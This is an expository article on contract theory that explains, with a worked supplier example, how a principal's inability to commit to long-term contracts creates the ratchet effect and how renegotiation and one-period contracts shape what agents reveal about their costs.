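# Can a principal commit to long-term contracts that reward agents for revealing private information?

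## What does the principal promise, and why is it tempted to break the promise?

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different aims and information. In its simplest model, a principal offers a contract to an agent, who can either refuse it or accept it and do the work. The principal might be an employer, a ministry buying aircraft, or a regulator that decides what an electricity company may earn. The agent knows something relevant to the bargain that the principal cannot see, most often its own cost of production. Economists call this private information the agent's type.

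A principal can get an agent to reveal its type by paying for the information, and economists know how to minimize that payment in a single transaction. But most relationships last longer. An employer sets next year's pay after seeing this year's output, and a regulator revises its prices after reading the company's accounts. Once the principal has learned that an agent's cost is low, it would rather stop paying for the information. An agent that expects this may reveal nothing.

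### The contract for a single period

*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) sets out the standard model with two types, and a numerical case shows the problem. Suppose q units of a good are worth 10q − q²/2 to the principal, so the marginal value, 10 − q, falls with each unit. The agent's unit cost is either 2 (the efficient type) or 4 (the inefficient type). The agent knows its own cost, but the principal knows only that the two are equally likely. The principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the agent refuses, it earns 0, its outside option. If it accepts, a court enforces the contract.

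If the principal knew the agent's cost, it would buy until one more unit was worth exactly what it cost to make, which means 8 units from an efficient agent and 6 from an inefficient one. It would pay only the production cost, 16 for the 8 units or 24 for the 6, and keep the whole surplus, which is the value of the goods minus that cost. The surplus is 32 with an efficient agent and 18 with an inefficient one, or 25 on average.

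Now suppose the principal doesn't know the agent's type and offers it a choice of both contracts. An efficient agent earns nothing by making 8 units for 16, but it earns 12 by making 6 units for 24, because those units cost it only 12 to make. So both types choose 6 units for 24, and the principal gets 18 whichever type it faces.

A workable menu has to respect what each type will choose for itself. Write qE and tE for the output and payment in the contract meant for the efficient agent, and qI and tI for those meant for the inefficient one. The incentive constraints require that neither type gains by taking the other's contract:

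- efficient: tE − 2qE ≥ tI − 2qI
- inefficient: tI − 4qI ≥ tE − 4qE

The participation constraints require that each type earns at least its outside option:

- efficient: tE − 2qE ≥ 0
- inefficient: tI − 4qI ≥ 0

With two types a menu of two contracts is enough; Laffont and Martimort prove that no more elaborate arrangement does better.

Only two of the four constraints bind. An efficient agent that takes the inefficient agent's contract earns what the inefficient agent would have earned, plus 2 per unit, because its cost is 2 lower. So if the inefficient agent breaks even, the efficient agent can earn at least 2qI, and its participation constraint is automatically satisfied. To pay as little as possible, the principal sets tI = 4qI, which leaves the inefficient agent with no profit, and tE = 2qE + 2qI, which leaves the efficient agent with 2qI. This profit above the outside option is the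 efficient agent's information rent, and it grows with the quantity the principal buys from the inefficient agent.

Putting these payments into the principal's expected gain leaves only the two outputs to choose:

½(10qE − qE²/2 − 2qE) + ½(10qI − qI²/2 − 4qI) − ½(2qI)

The efficient agent's rent depends on the inefficient agent's output but not on its own, so the principal leaves the efficient agent's output at 8 units and reduces the inefficient agent's. Cutting the inefficient agent's output from 6 units to 5 lowers the surplus with that agent from 18 to 17.5, but it lowers the efficient agent's rent from 12 to 10. Since the types are equally likely, the principal gains on average. A further cut to 4 lowers the surplus by 1.5 and the rent by 2. Going down to 3 would lower the surplus by 2.5 and the rent by only 2, so the principal stops at 4. In general, if ν is the probability that the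 agent is efficient, the principal buys from the inefficient type until the marginal value of the good equals 4 + 2ν/(1 − ν). At ν = ½ this is 6, and solving 10 − q = 6 gives 4 units.

| | Output | Payment | Agent's profit | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type known, efficient | 8 | 16 | 0 | 32 |
| Type known, inefficient | 6 | 24 | 0 | 18 |
| Type unknown, efficient | 8 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
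| Type unknown, inefficient | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

An inefficient agent would not want the larger contract, since producing 8 units would cost it 32 and the contract pays only 24. The principal expects 20 from this menu, compared with 25 if it knew the agent's type. Rent accounts for 4 of the missing 5 (a payment of 8, half the time), and reduced output accounts for the other 1 (a loss of 2 in surplus, half the time). The principal would do worse with simpler alternatives. It would expect at most 18 from a single contract for both types, and 16 if it avoided paying rent by refusing to deal with inefficient agents.

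### Breach and renegotiation

If the parties deal only once, the principal cannot use what it learns from the agent's choice, because the relationship ends once the agent delivers its 8 or 4 units and is paid. We therefore assume that they deal twice and that the agent's unit cost c is the same both times. Each side's total is its first-period earnings plus δ times its second-period earnings. For the agent, this is t₁ − cq₁ + δ(t₂ − cq₂), where the subscripts mark the periods. The discount factor δ can be larger than 1 because the second period can represent a much longer time than the first.

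Suppose the principal promises to offer the same menu in both periods, which is the best plan for a principal who cannot break promises. The agent's first choice then reveals its type.

If the agent delivered 8 units, the principal now knows that they cost 16, and it has promised to pay 24 for the next 8. It could pay 16 instead, and the agent would still produce because it has no better alternative. Output and surplus would stay the same, but 8 would move from the agent to the principal. When the principal unilaterally changes the promised terms at the agent's expense, this is called breach or reneging.

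If the agent delivered 4 units, the principal faces a different temptation. Both parties now know that the unit cost is 4 and that 6 units is the sensible quantity. The two extra units would cost the agent 8 to make and are worth 10 to the principal, so the surplus would rise from 16 to 18. Any additional payment between 8 and 10 would leave neither side worse off. Agreeing to replace a binding contract in this way is called renegotiation. If the principal makes the proposal, it will offer 24 for the 6 units and keep the whole gain of 2.

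It is hard to see who could object at that point, because the principal held output down to 4 only to make the inefficient agent's contract unattractive to an efficient one, and by the second period the agents have already sorted themselves. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) compares this to a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied and everyone would be happier without the test, but if they expect her to cancel it, they won't study.

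The cost of changing output can eliminate the gain from renegotiation, however. Laffont and Martimort note that a producer may have to build capacity for a given output, and that adding to it later may cost too much. In the example, any adjustment cost above 2 keeps output at 4. Such costs don't prevent breach, because breach only transfers money.

### Why the agent reacts at the start

Suppose the principal offers the one-period menu in the first period and takes the agent's choice as showing its true type. An efficient agent can reveal its type by making 8 units or pose as inefficient by making 4. It earns 8 in the first period either way, so the two choices differ only in what it earns in the second.

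| Second period | Reveals its type at once | Poses as inefficient at first |
|---|---|---|
| The promised menu stands | 8 + 8δ | 8 + 8δ |
| The parties may renegotiate | 8 + 8δ | 8 + 12δ |
| The principal may change the terms alone | 8 | 8 + 12δ |

The figure of 12 is the profit an efficient agent makes by taking the contract that the principal offers to an agent it believes is inefficient. That contract pays 24 for 6 units, which the efficient agent can produce at a cost of 12. If the promised menu stands, honesty and posing as inefficient pay the same, so a token extra payment is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the parties may renegotiate, posing pays 4δ more than honesty. Renegotiation takes nothing from an honest agent and harms no one in the second period, but it makes lying more attractive in the first. If the principal can change the terms alone, the advantage of posing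 grows to 12δ, and agents hide good performance to avoid harder terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect.

So the menu that worked for one period no longer separates the types. The principal must either pay the efficient agent more to reveal its type early or accept learning less.

The principal can learn more or less about an agent's type, so the theory needs a rule for what the principal believes. It uses Bayes' rule, which calculates the probability of each type from the original odds and how each type is expected to behave. Suppose there are 100 agents, 50 efficient and 50 inefficient, and that all of the inefficient agents and half of the efficient ones make 4 units. Then 75 agents make 4 units, and 25 of them are efficient. A principal that sees an agent make 4 units should therefore put the probability that the agent is efficient at one third, which is called its posterior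 belief.

The principal's later offers have to fit that belief. The formula for the one-period menu gives 5 units for the inefficient type at a posterior of one third, compared with 6 at zero and 4 at the original one half. At one third, an efficient agent who has not yet revealed its type earns a rent of 10. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, a study of a regulator and a firm over two periods, Laffont and Tirole (1988) require that the regulator's second-period offer be its best given what it believes at that date, even after unexpected behaviour. Agents then discount any promise that the principal would not want to carry out later. Game theorists call such strategies, combined with Bayesian updating, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

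### How far a promise can bind

Under full commitment, the principal fixes all later terms at the start and cannot change them, whatever it learns and even if the agent would agree to a change. It must keep paying 24 to an agent whose cost it knows to be 2. More strangely, it must also keep buying 4 units from an inefficient agent when both of them would prefer 6. Dewatripont and Maskin observe that courts do not usually stop two parties from rescinding an old contract and signing a new one. If both parties want to drop the old terms, neither will sue to enforce them. Laffont and Martimort therefore treat a commitment never to renegotiate as an extreme assumption about how perfect the judicial system is.

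A weaker and more realistic promise is a long-term contract open to renegotiation. The court holds each party to the contract against the other's will, but the two can agree to replace it. The efficient agent's 24 is then safe, but the inefficient agent's 4 units are not. Dewatripont and Maskin show that the freedom to renegotiate cannot help parties who are able to write a complete contract, because they could have written into it any later revision that was useful from the standpoint of the first day. The freedom only adds revisions that they would have wanted to rule out.

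With one-period contracts, the court enforces only the current period's terms. The principal can say anything about the next period, but when that period comes, it offers whatever terms then suit it, and the agent is free to quit. Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, compared all three arrangements for a buyer and a supplier over two periods. They started from the economist Mathias Dewatripont's result that, under asymmetric information, the best long-term contract is generally one the parties will later want to change.

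The most obvious reason a government might be stuck with one-period contracts, even when a longer promise would serve it better, is that administrations change. Laffont and Tirole (1988) point out that the current administration cannot bind future ones, and add that a principal of this kind probably gives the future less weight than the firm does. Even long regulatory contracts expire. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* puts the usual limit at five to seven years in Britain, where these contracts are unusually long, and a firm's costs may well persist beyond that.

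Private parties face a different obstacle. Contracts are costly to write and people cannot foresee everything, so somebody in the organisation ends up with discretion and can use what the agent has revealed. Laffont and Tirole have in mind new tasks and technologies that nobody can describe in advance. An agent that handles today's task cheaply will probably handle tomorrow's cheaply too, and the employer will remember this when it sets the terms for a job that no earlier contract covered.

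Even where a long-term contract exists, courts have a limited ability to enforce it. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, study a buyer and a seller whose cost is private. A court can easily count the units delivered but can hardly judge their quality, so a seller may take an advance and then supply inferior goods, and a buyer may delay or withhold payment. The parties cannot solve this by writing a huge fine into the contract, because courts routinely strike down damages that look like a penalty rather than compensation. In the numerical example, compensation would be enough to deter breach, because a buyer that had to cover the agent's loss of 8 would gain nothing by breaking the contract. The ban on penalties therefore matters when the court underestimates the loss or cannot establish that a breach took place.

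Workers seem to have understood the problem without the theory. Laffont and Tirole quote the organisational psychologists Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn, who describe a tradition among piece-rate workers, "not without some factual basis", that management will not keep paying a high rate to those who earn well above the standard. Laffont and Tirole also repeat a colleague's account of garment workers at Levi's who hid their finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

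## What is the best contract if the principal can bind itself, and when does binding matter?

Under full commitment, the principal can make second-period terms depend in any way on what happened in the first period. It might buy little from an inefficient agent at first and more later, or pay an efficient agent a large sum early and nothing extra afterwards. If the agent's cost never changes, no such scheme earns the principal more than offering the one-period menu twice.

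### A cost that never changes

The proof treats the two periods of a contract as if they were random outcomes. Because the agent learns nothing new between the periods, a single report of its type at the start is enough to fix all the terms of any two-period contract.

Now suppose a lottery picks the terms of a one-period contract. With probability 1/(1 + δ) the parties trade on the old first-period terms, and with probability δ/(1 + δ) they trade on the old second-period terms. The agent's expected profit from each report is the old two-period total divided by 1 + δ. Dividing every total by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is most profitable, so both types still accept and report honestly. The principal's expected gain is also its old total divided by 1 + δ.

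A two-period contract can therefore earn more than 1 + δ times the one-period optimum only if some lottery beats the best fixed menu, and no lottery does. Replacing the random output and payment with their averages leaves the agent's expected profit unchanged, because that profit is linear in both. The principal prefers the certain average quantity to the lottery, because each further unit is worth less to it than the last. The best one-period menu earns 20, so two periods can earn at most 20(1 + δ), which is 40 when δ = 1. Offering 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16 in both periods earns this maximum.

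Suppose the principal buys 3 units from an inefficient agent in the first period and 5 in the second. The efficient agent's total rent is 2 for each of those 8 units, or 16, the same as when the principal buys 4 units in each period. But the surplus with an inefficient agent is 13.5 + 17.5 = 31 instead of 32, so the principal's expected gain falls to 39.5.

Laffont and Tirole (1988) credit the result to Roberts (1983) and to Baron and Besanko (1984), whose *Regulation Information in a continuing Relationship* studies a regulator that can fix its policy for the whole regulatory horizon. Laffont and Tirole say the principal in effect commits itself not to use what it learns in the first period. It agrees not to breach the contract to take away the efficient agent's rent, and not to renegotiate it to raise the inefficient agent's output.

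### A new cost every period

Costs change, and often only the agent notices. Suppose the agent draws a new cost in the second period, again 2 or 4 with equal probability, regardless of its first cost. When it signs the contract, it knows its first cost but can predict its second no better than the principal can.

The principal can now promise an efficient second period, with a choice of 8 units for 28 or 6 units for 24. An agent that draws the low cost earns 12, just enough to stop it from taking the smaller contract, and an agent that draws the high cost breaks even. Whether its current cost is 2 or 4, the agent therefore expects a second-period rent of 6. So the principal can charge 6δ on signing without driving either type away or changing which first-period contract it prefers. With δ = 1, the principal expects 19 from second-period trade, and the fee of 6 brings this to 25, the entire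 second-period surplus. It still earns only 20 in the first period, because the agent already knew its first-period cost when it signed, so the principal's total is 45. Besanko (1985), in *Multiple period Contracts between Principal and Agent with Adverse Selection*, likewise found that with risk-neutral parties and independent types, all the inefficiency falls in the first period.

The agent has to pay before it learns its second cost. If that cost turns out to be high, the agent has lost 6, but quitting would not bring the money back. More generally, a principal can ask for a large bond on signing and return it later, so that the agent never gains by leaving. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, use such bonds to ignore every participation constraint after the first date. They add that bonds hurt agents who want to spread their spending evenly over time.

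Some agents cannot pay in advance. Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Reward Design*, considers an employer who wants a worker to come to the office, at a cost that varies daily and that only the worker knows. If the employer holds a deposit of $100, it can demand attendance every day and pay only the average cost, because even on a bad day the worker comes in to save the deposit. If payments can only go from employer to worker, the employer can hold back wages instead. In Liu's two-day illustration, the cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A worker who comes in on the first day earns 0.6, but the employer pays it only if the worker also comes in on the second day, when it adds the average cost of 0.5. The total of 1.1 is more than the highest possible cost, so a worker who has earned the first day's wage always comes in on the second.

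Deposits and delayed wages both leave the agent's money in the principal's hands, so it matters whether the principal keeps its word. In the example, once the principal has collected its fee of 6, the promised menu will earn it 19 on average, while the ordinary one-period menu would earn it 20. Output is already efficient, so no change would benefit both parties, but the principal would gain 1 by breaking its promise before the agent chooses. An agent that foresaw this would expect a rent of only 4 and pay no more than that on signing, so the principal would get at most 24 from the second period instead of 25. A binding promise therefore has some value even when the agent's first choice reveals nothing about its later cost.

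### A cost that tends to persist

Most real costs lie somewhere between these extremes: a cheap producer this year will probably be a cheap producer next year. Battaglini (2005), in *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers*, worked out the best contract for a seller and a buyer who deal with each other indefinitely. The buyer's valuation is high or low, and it follows a Markov process, which means that the chance of each valuation next period depends only on the current one. For a buyer who has reported a low valuation in every period so far, the seller supplies

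q = θL − (θH − θL) × (μH/μL) × [(Pr(H|H) − Pr(H|L)) / Pr(L|L)]^(t − 1)

Here t is the current period, and θH and θL are the high and low values that a buyer puts on one more unit. They are also the efficient quantities, because producing q units costs the seller q²/2. The prior probabilities of a high and a low valuation are μH and μL. Pr(H|L) is the chance that a buyer with a low valuation now will have a high one next period, and the other conditional probabilities are defined the same way. Once a buyer reports a high valuation, the seller supplies the efficient quantity forever, even if the buyer's valuation later falls.

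The supplier example has the same structure. Trading q units at unit cost c creates a surplus of (10 − c)q − q²/2, so an efficient agent corresponds to θH = 8 and an inefficient one to θL = 6. Suppose the agent keeps its previous cost with probability 80% in each period. The expression in square brackets is then (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. An agent that has always been inefficient produces 4 units in the first period, 4.5 in the second, about 4.9 in the third and 5.85 in the tenth. If the cost never changes, the expression equals 1 and output stays at 4. If each cost is independent of the last, the expression equals zero and output reaches 6 in the second period.

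The principal arrives at 4.5 by weighing the surplus from one more unit of second-period output against the rent it creates. The principal buys the extra unit from an agent that has been inefficient in both periods. It must then pay 2 more to an agent that first reported a high cost and has since become efficient, or that agent would keep claiming a high cost. A truly inefficient agent has a 20% chance of becoming efficient, so it would pay 0.4 in advance for the chance to receive this 2. An efficient agent posing as inefficient would pay the same 0.4, but it has an 80% chance of collecting, which is worth 1.6. Posing therefore pays 1.2 more than before, and the principal must raise the efficient agent's rent by 1.2 to keep it honest. Half of all agents start out efficient, so the expected cost is 0.6. At output q, the extra unit adds surplus of about 6 − q, but only if the agent starts inefficient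 and stays so, which has a probability of 0.4. The expected gain equals the expected cost when 0.4(6 − q) = 0.6, which gives an output of 4.5.

This also explains why the distortion ends permanently once the agent reports being efficient. An efficient agent that pretends to be inefficient never receives the terms that follow a report of being efficient, so the principal can make those terms efficient without making the lie more attractive.

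Battaglini proves that if the buyer's valuation has even a small chance of changing each period, the seller's average profit approaches the whole surplus and the buyer's average rent approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The buyer's current valuation is almost no help in predicting its valuation in the distant future, so the seller can charge in advance for nearly all the surplus from later trade. If the valuation never changes, the seller's average profit stays at the one-period level, however patient the parties are.

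The seller can also carry out the contract by giving the buyer an option to buy the production technology as soon as it reports a high valuation. The option's price falls over time. A buyer that has reported only low valuations cannot buy the technology, because the seller needs to control later quantities to make it unattractive for a high-valuation buyer to report a low valuation.

### Which promises come under strain

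By the second period, the principal has seen the agent's first choice and would often prefer different terms. The table covers an agent that chose the inefficient contract in the first period and is still inefficient in the second, with δ = 1. The third column applies the one-period formula to the principal's posterior belief.

| Chance that the cost stays the same | Promised second-period output | Output the principal would then choose | Principal's expected total under full commitment |
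|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 41.85 |
| 60% | 5.33 | 4.67 | 43.87 |
| 50% (independent) | 6 | 4 | 45 |

At 80% persistence, the principal wants to buy more than it promised. The agent would agree to renegotiate, because a larger quantity also raises the rent it would earn if its cost had fallen. At 60%, the principal wants to buy less, which would reduce the agent's expected rent. The agent would refuse, so the contract holds as long as a court enforces it. The principal switches from wanting to buy less to wanting to buy more at two thirds. Battaglini's general condition for a contract that nobody will renegotiate is Pr(L|L) ≤ 1 − μH × Pr(H|H). Where it fails, the parties would renegotiate only in the early periods. At 80% persistence, the principal no longer wants to renegotiate by the sixth period, because the promised distortion is then smaller than the one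 it would choose in a new contract.

If the agent chose the efficient contract at first, its later output is efficient, so renegotiation can't benefit both sides. But the principal can still gain by breaching the contract. At 80% persistence, the principal earns 19.6 on average in the second period if it keeps its promise to pay 28 for 8 units or 24 for 6 units. It could earn 25.6 by offering only 16 for 8 units and turning away an agent whose cost had risen.

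So a long-term contract can survive when the parties are free to renegotiate it if types change enough, but never when they are constant. In 2007, Battaglini returned to limited commitment with changing types. Salanie and Rey (1990), in *Long-term, Short-term and Renegotiation*, asked when a series of shorter contracts can replace a long one.

### How long the first secret matters

With only two types, a single switch is enough to end the distortion. Pavan and colleagues allow a continuous range of types and find one rule behind the various patterns. In one of their examples a buyer values x units at date t at (a + θt)x, and they cost the seller x²/2 to produce. The efficient quantity is a + θt. If the seller can commit itself, it supplies

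xt = a + θt − [(1 − F(θ0)) / f(θ0)] × It

or nothing, if this is negative. The constant a is the same for every buyer, θt is the buyer's type at date t, and θ0 is its type on signing, at date 0. F(θ0) is the share of buyers whose initial type is θ0 or lower, and f(θ0) is the density of buyers at θ0. The fraction expresses the trade-off from the one-period menu: supplying more to buyers at θ0 creates surplus with them, but it raises the rent of every buyer above them.

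What Pavan and colleagues call the impulse response measures how much the type at date t would change if the initial type were slightly different and all the random shocks in between stayed the same. Suppose initial types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each later type is 0.8 times the previous one plus a random shock. The impulse response is then 0.8^t, and under the best contract a buyer with initial type θ0 receives (1 − θ0) × 0.8^t units less than the efficient quantity at date t. A buyer that starts at 0.5 receives 0.5 units less at first, 0.4 less at the next date and 0.32 less at the one after.

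The impulse response does not measure how well the first type predicts the later one. If each type equals the previous one plus a shock, the impulse response is 1 however large the shocks are, and the distortion never fades. Baron and Besanko called their two-period version of the impulse response a measure of informativeness, a name that Pavan and colleagues reject for this reason. In other examples, the impulse response grows for a while, and the distortion grows with it.

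The same idea explains the 0.75 in the supplier example, as Pavan and colleagues show in a supplement to *Dynamic Mechanism Design*. Of 100 inefficient agents, 80 remain inefficient in the next period. If all 100 had been efficient, the same shocks would have made only 20 of them inefficient. The earlier type therefore matters for 60 of the 80, or 75%. It does not matter for an agent that switches, because the shock that changed the agent's cost would have led to the same current cost from either type.

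In the general formula, the principal maximises total surplus minus a deduction for the agent's rent at each date. The deduction is the same fraction times the impulse response times how strongly the agent's payoff depends on its type at that date. The agent earns a rent only from its initial type, because it can pay in advance for whatever it will learn later. Implementing a given plan therefore costs the principal no more than if the principal could observe every later shock. Pavan and colleagues take this point from the economists Péter Eső and Balázs Szentes.

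The formula ensures only that buyers can't gain from small lies about their initial type, so one has to check afterwards that they can't gain from larger lies or from lies at later dates. This check can fail when a type usually stays the same but occasionally changes to an unrelated value. The impulse response is then 1 for buyers whose type has not changed and 0 for everyone else. The formula would reduce supply only to those whose type has not changed, and they could avoid the reduction by reporting a slightly different type.

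### What a binding promise is worth

The value of commitment is how much more the principal can earn when it can bind itself than when it cannot. This value is never negative, because a principal with full commitment could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. It depends on which weaker promises the principal can still make, such as the "fairness" arrangement in Baron and Besanko (1987), *Commitment and Fairness in a Continuing Regulatory Relationship*, which limits how far a regulator can exploit what a firm has revealed.

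Commitment has no value if there is an optimal mechanism (the principal's whole set of terms) that the principal would not want to change, given one of the agent's best replies to it. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, proves that this holds if, after any sufficiently small change to the optimal mechanism, the agent still has a best reply that would have given the principal its maximum payoff under the original terms. Roughly, if the principal wanted to change the terms while the agent behaved this way, it could have done better by committing to a small change in that direction, so the original mechanism would not have been optimal.

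When the agent has finitely many strategies, there is a simpler test. Commitment has no value if the principal's gain is continuous at the optimal mechanism, meaning that tiny changes in the terms cause only tiny changes in the gain. Here, the gain from each mechanism is what the principal gets if an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. In Hancart's example, a principal decides how much to invest in two goods, and an agent who may hold proof of its own productivity chooses whether to show it and whether to improve its skills. Small changes to the principal's plan never cause a sudden loss.

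The supplier example with a constant cost fails the test. Under the repeated menu with δ = 1, an efficient agent earns 16 whether it is honest or poses as inefficient, and the principal gains 40 only if the agent is honest. If the principal takes one cent off the second payment for 8 units, the efficient agent strictly prefers to pose as inefficient. Both types then deliver 4 units for 16 in each period, and the principal's gain drops from 40 to 32. Adding a cent instead would make honesty strictly better for the agent, but the menu would no longer be optimal, and the test applies only at an optimum.

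A principal without full commitment cannot earn 40, whether it is limited to one-period contracts or has a long-term contract that the parties may renegotiate. To earn 40, it must buy exactly 8 units from an efficient agent and 4 from an inefficient one in both periods, since it earns less with any other quantities. But those first-period quantities reveal the agent's cost, and the principal and an inefficient agent will then agree on 6 units for the second period. This argument is needed because Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not by itself rule out earning 40 without full commitment.

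## What happens when only one-period contracts can be enforced?

With one-period contracts, the principal in the supplier example begins the second period by offering the best one-period menu given its current beliefs about the agent's cost. The first period is harder because the principal must decide how much to learn about that cost and what to pay for the information. As before, the unit cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and δ = 1.

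### Paying for the information in advance

Suppose the principal wants the two types to choose different contracts at once. An honest agent of either type then earns nothing in the second period, while an efficient agent that posed as inefficient would earn 12. The principal therefore has to pay an efficient agent an extra 12 for being honest, and it has to pay in the first period, since no court would enforce a promise to pay later. Adding this to the production cost and the ordinary rent of 2qI gives

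tE = 2qE + 2qI + 12

With the usual outputs of 8 and 4, the payment is 36. That satisfies the efficient agent, but it also attracts the inefficient one, which can make the 8 units at a cost of 32 and keep the remaining 4. In the second period, the principal believes this agent is efficient and offers 16 for another 8 units. The agent refuses and leaves. This strategy, which economists call take-the-money-and-run, works because an agent that overstates its efficiency can quit before the harder terms apply.

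To prevent it, the principal must make sure that an inefficient agent earns nothing from the larger contract, so tE − 4qE can't be more than 0. Substituting the payment above gives

qE − qI ≥ 6

The two outputs in the one-period menu differ by only 4, and the principal loses least by widening this gap if each output moves by one unit. Raising the efficient agent's output from 8 to 9 lowers the surplus with that agent by 0.5. Cutting the inefficient agent's output from 4 to 3 lowers surplus by 2.5 but saves 2 in rent, for a net loss of 0.5. Moving only one of the outputs by two units would reduce the principal's payoff by 2.

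So the inefficient agent makes 3 units and the efficient agent makes 9, more than the 8 it would make if the principal knew its cost. The efficient agent is still paid 36, but that is what it would cost an inefficient agent to make 9 units. The principal gains 13.5 from either type in the first period and 25 on average in the second, for a total of 38.5.

### Learning nothing, or only a little

The principal could instead offer everyone the same contract in the first period, 6 units for 24. It gains 18 but learns nothing. In the second period it offers the ordinary menu and expects 20, so pooling earns 38 in total.

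| | First-period outputs | Second-period outputs | Efficient agent's total profit | Principal's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 8 and 4 | 8 and 4 | 16 | 40 |
| One-period contracts, separation | 9 and 3 | 8 and 6 | 18 | 38.5 |
| One-period contracts, pooling | 6 and 6 | 8 and 4 | 20 | 38 |

Compared with pooling, separation lowers the principal's payoff by 4.5 in the first period and raises it by 5 in the second, a net gain of only 0.5. Pooling would be better for the principal if it gave the second period less than 0.9 times the weight of the first while the agent still weighted them equally. Laffont and Tirole (1988) likewise note that pooling becomes even more likely when a government gives the future less weight than the firm does.

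The outcome also depends on the common discount factor, δ. Separating the agents requires outputs that differ by at least 6δ. When δ is at most two thirds, the principal can keep the outputs at 8 and 4 and pay the efficient agent 12δ more. Above two thirds, it has to change the outputs as well, and above 10/9 it does better by pooling.

A compromise might seem attractive, with some efficient agents revealing themselves and others not. Suppose half of them do. The principal's posterior belief after seeing the smaller contract is then one third, at which an efficient agent still in hiding earns 10 in the second period. The principal has to pay only 10 in advance instead of 12, and the gap between outputs can shrink to 5. But the best it can do with outputs of 9.75 and 4.75 is a total of about 37.9, less than it gets from either extreme. If a share x of the efficient agents reveal themselves,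 the principal expects

38 − x² + x³ + x⁴/2

This falls until x reaches one half and then rises to 38.5. It doesn't help here if inefficient agents randomise too.

The principal could also refuse to buy from inefficient agents in the first period. It would offer only 8 units for 28, which covers the efficient agent's cost of 16 and the 12 the agent could earn later by staying out. An inefficient agent would lose 4 on this contract, so the types would separate without changing the efficient agent's output. But the principal would give up all first-period trade with half the agents, and its total would fall to 35.

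### From Soviet targets to a planner without promises

Economists first encountered the ratchet effect in Soviet planning, where a factory that met its target received a higher one the next year. The name refers to a ratchet wheel, which turns only one way. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs a bigger reward now against more ambitious targets later. The enterprise knows the rule the planner will use to revise its targets. A planner that can announce such a rule and stick to it already has a good deal of commitment power.

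In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985), the planner cannot commit to a long-term contract. The firm has one of two productivity levels, and the planner pays it a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit it produces. After seeing the first year's output, the planner updates its belief about the firm's productivity and chooses whichever scheme it prefers for the next year.

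With a linear scheme of this kind, both types face the same price per unit, so the planner can't offer a large sum meant only for an efficient firm. An inefficient firm therefore has no opportunity to accept such a sum and then quit. It will earn no rent in the second period whatever the planner believes, so it produces the quantity that maximises its current profit. An efficient firm either maximises its own current profit or copies the inefficient firm's output, which lowers its profit now but earns it a rent later.

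Let A(b) be the profit that an efficient firm gives up by copying when the bonus is b. Let R(ν) be its second-period rent when the planner believes that the firm is efficient with probability ν, so that R(0) is the rent of a firm that has fooled the planner completely. If the prior probability is ν₁, Freixas and colleagues show that

- the types separate if A(b) ≥ δR(0);
- they pool if A(b) ≤ δR(ν₁);
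- in between, the efficient firm randomises, just often enough that the planner's posterior belief makes copying and honesty equally profitable.

They work through a case in which producing y units costs ky²/(2θ), where k is a constant and θ is the firm's productivity, either θH or θL. To separate the types, the bonus must be at least

√[δθH/(θH − θL)]

times the "shadow price" of output, which is what a unit is worth to society after allowing for the cost of raising money to pay for it. In a single period the planner would never set the bonus above the shadow price. With δ = 1, it has to set it 41% higher if one type is twice as productive as the other, and at more than three times the shadow price if the difference is only 10%.

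If the ordinary one-period bonus is enough to separate the types, the planner uses it. Otherwise, if copying becomes more costly as the bonus rises, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the one-period bonus. The planner may also do best when efficient firms randomise, which leaves some of them unidentified. For other parameter values, it does best to shut the less efficient firm out of the first period, even though it would want both types to produce if there were only one period.

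Even a generous bonus doesn't remove the problem. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) describes a dispute about workers on piece rates. The labour economist Edward Lazear argued that sufficiently strong incentives overcome the ratchet effect without any loss of efficiency. Robert Gibbons then showed that Lazear had implicitly assumed a long-term commitment, without which the employer can't induce the more productive workers to make an efficient effort.

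When the planner can offer any menu instead of a single price, the inefficient firm's temptation to take the first-period payment and leave matters again. In *Comparative Statics of the Optimal Dynamic Incentive Contract*, Laffont and Tirole (1987) solved this problem for two types of regulated firm. In a single period only the efficient type's incentive constraint binds, but over two periods both types' constraints generally can, as they do at outputs of 9 and 3 in the supplier example. Several patterns of behaviour are possible, including one in which both types randomise between the same two cost levels, and Laffont and Tirole had to find the best scheme numerically. The number of patterns grows quickly with the number of types, so this approach is hard to extend.

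### A regulated firm with any of a range of costs

Laffont and Tirole (1988) therefore turned to a firm whose type can lie anywhere in an interval. The firm carries out one project in each of two periods, and each project costs

c = β − e

The firm's type β is its cost before the manager makes any effort e to reduce it, so a lower β means a more efficient firm. The regulator observes the final cost c but can't tell whether a low cost comes from an efficient firm or a hard-working manager. It reimburses the cost and pays an additional sum s. The manager's payoff is s minus the disutility of effort, which grows faster and faster as effort rises. A convenient form for this disutility is αe²/2, where a larger α means that effort becomes unpleasant more quickly.

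If the regulator knew β, it would want the manager to increase effort until saving another dollar caused a dollar's worth of disutility. With quadratic disutility, this happens at e = 1/α. The regulator would compensate the manager for that effort and leave no profit.

When it doesn't know β, events unfold in this order:

1. The regulator announces how much it will pay for each possible first-period cost.
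2. The firm chooses its effort, or quits.
3. The regulator observes the cost, pays the firm and updates its belief about β.
4. The regulator announces the payments that are best for it given that belief, and the firm again chooses its effort or quits.

In a single period, under a standard condition on the distribution of β, the best scheme assigns each type a different cost and so reveals β exactly. Laffont and Tirole prove that when there are two periods, no first-period scheme, however generous, can do this.

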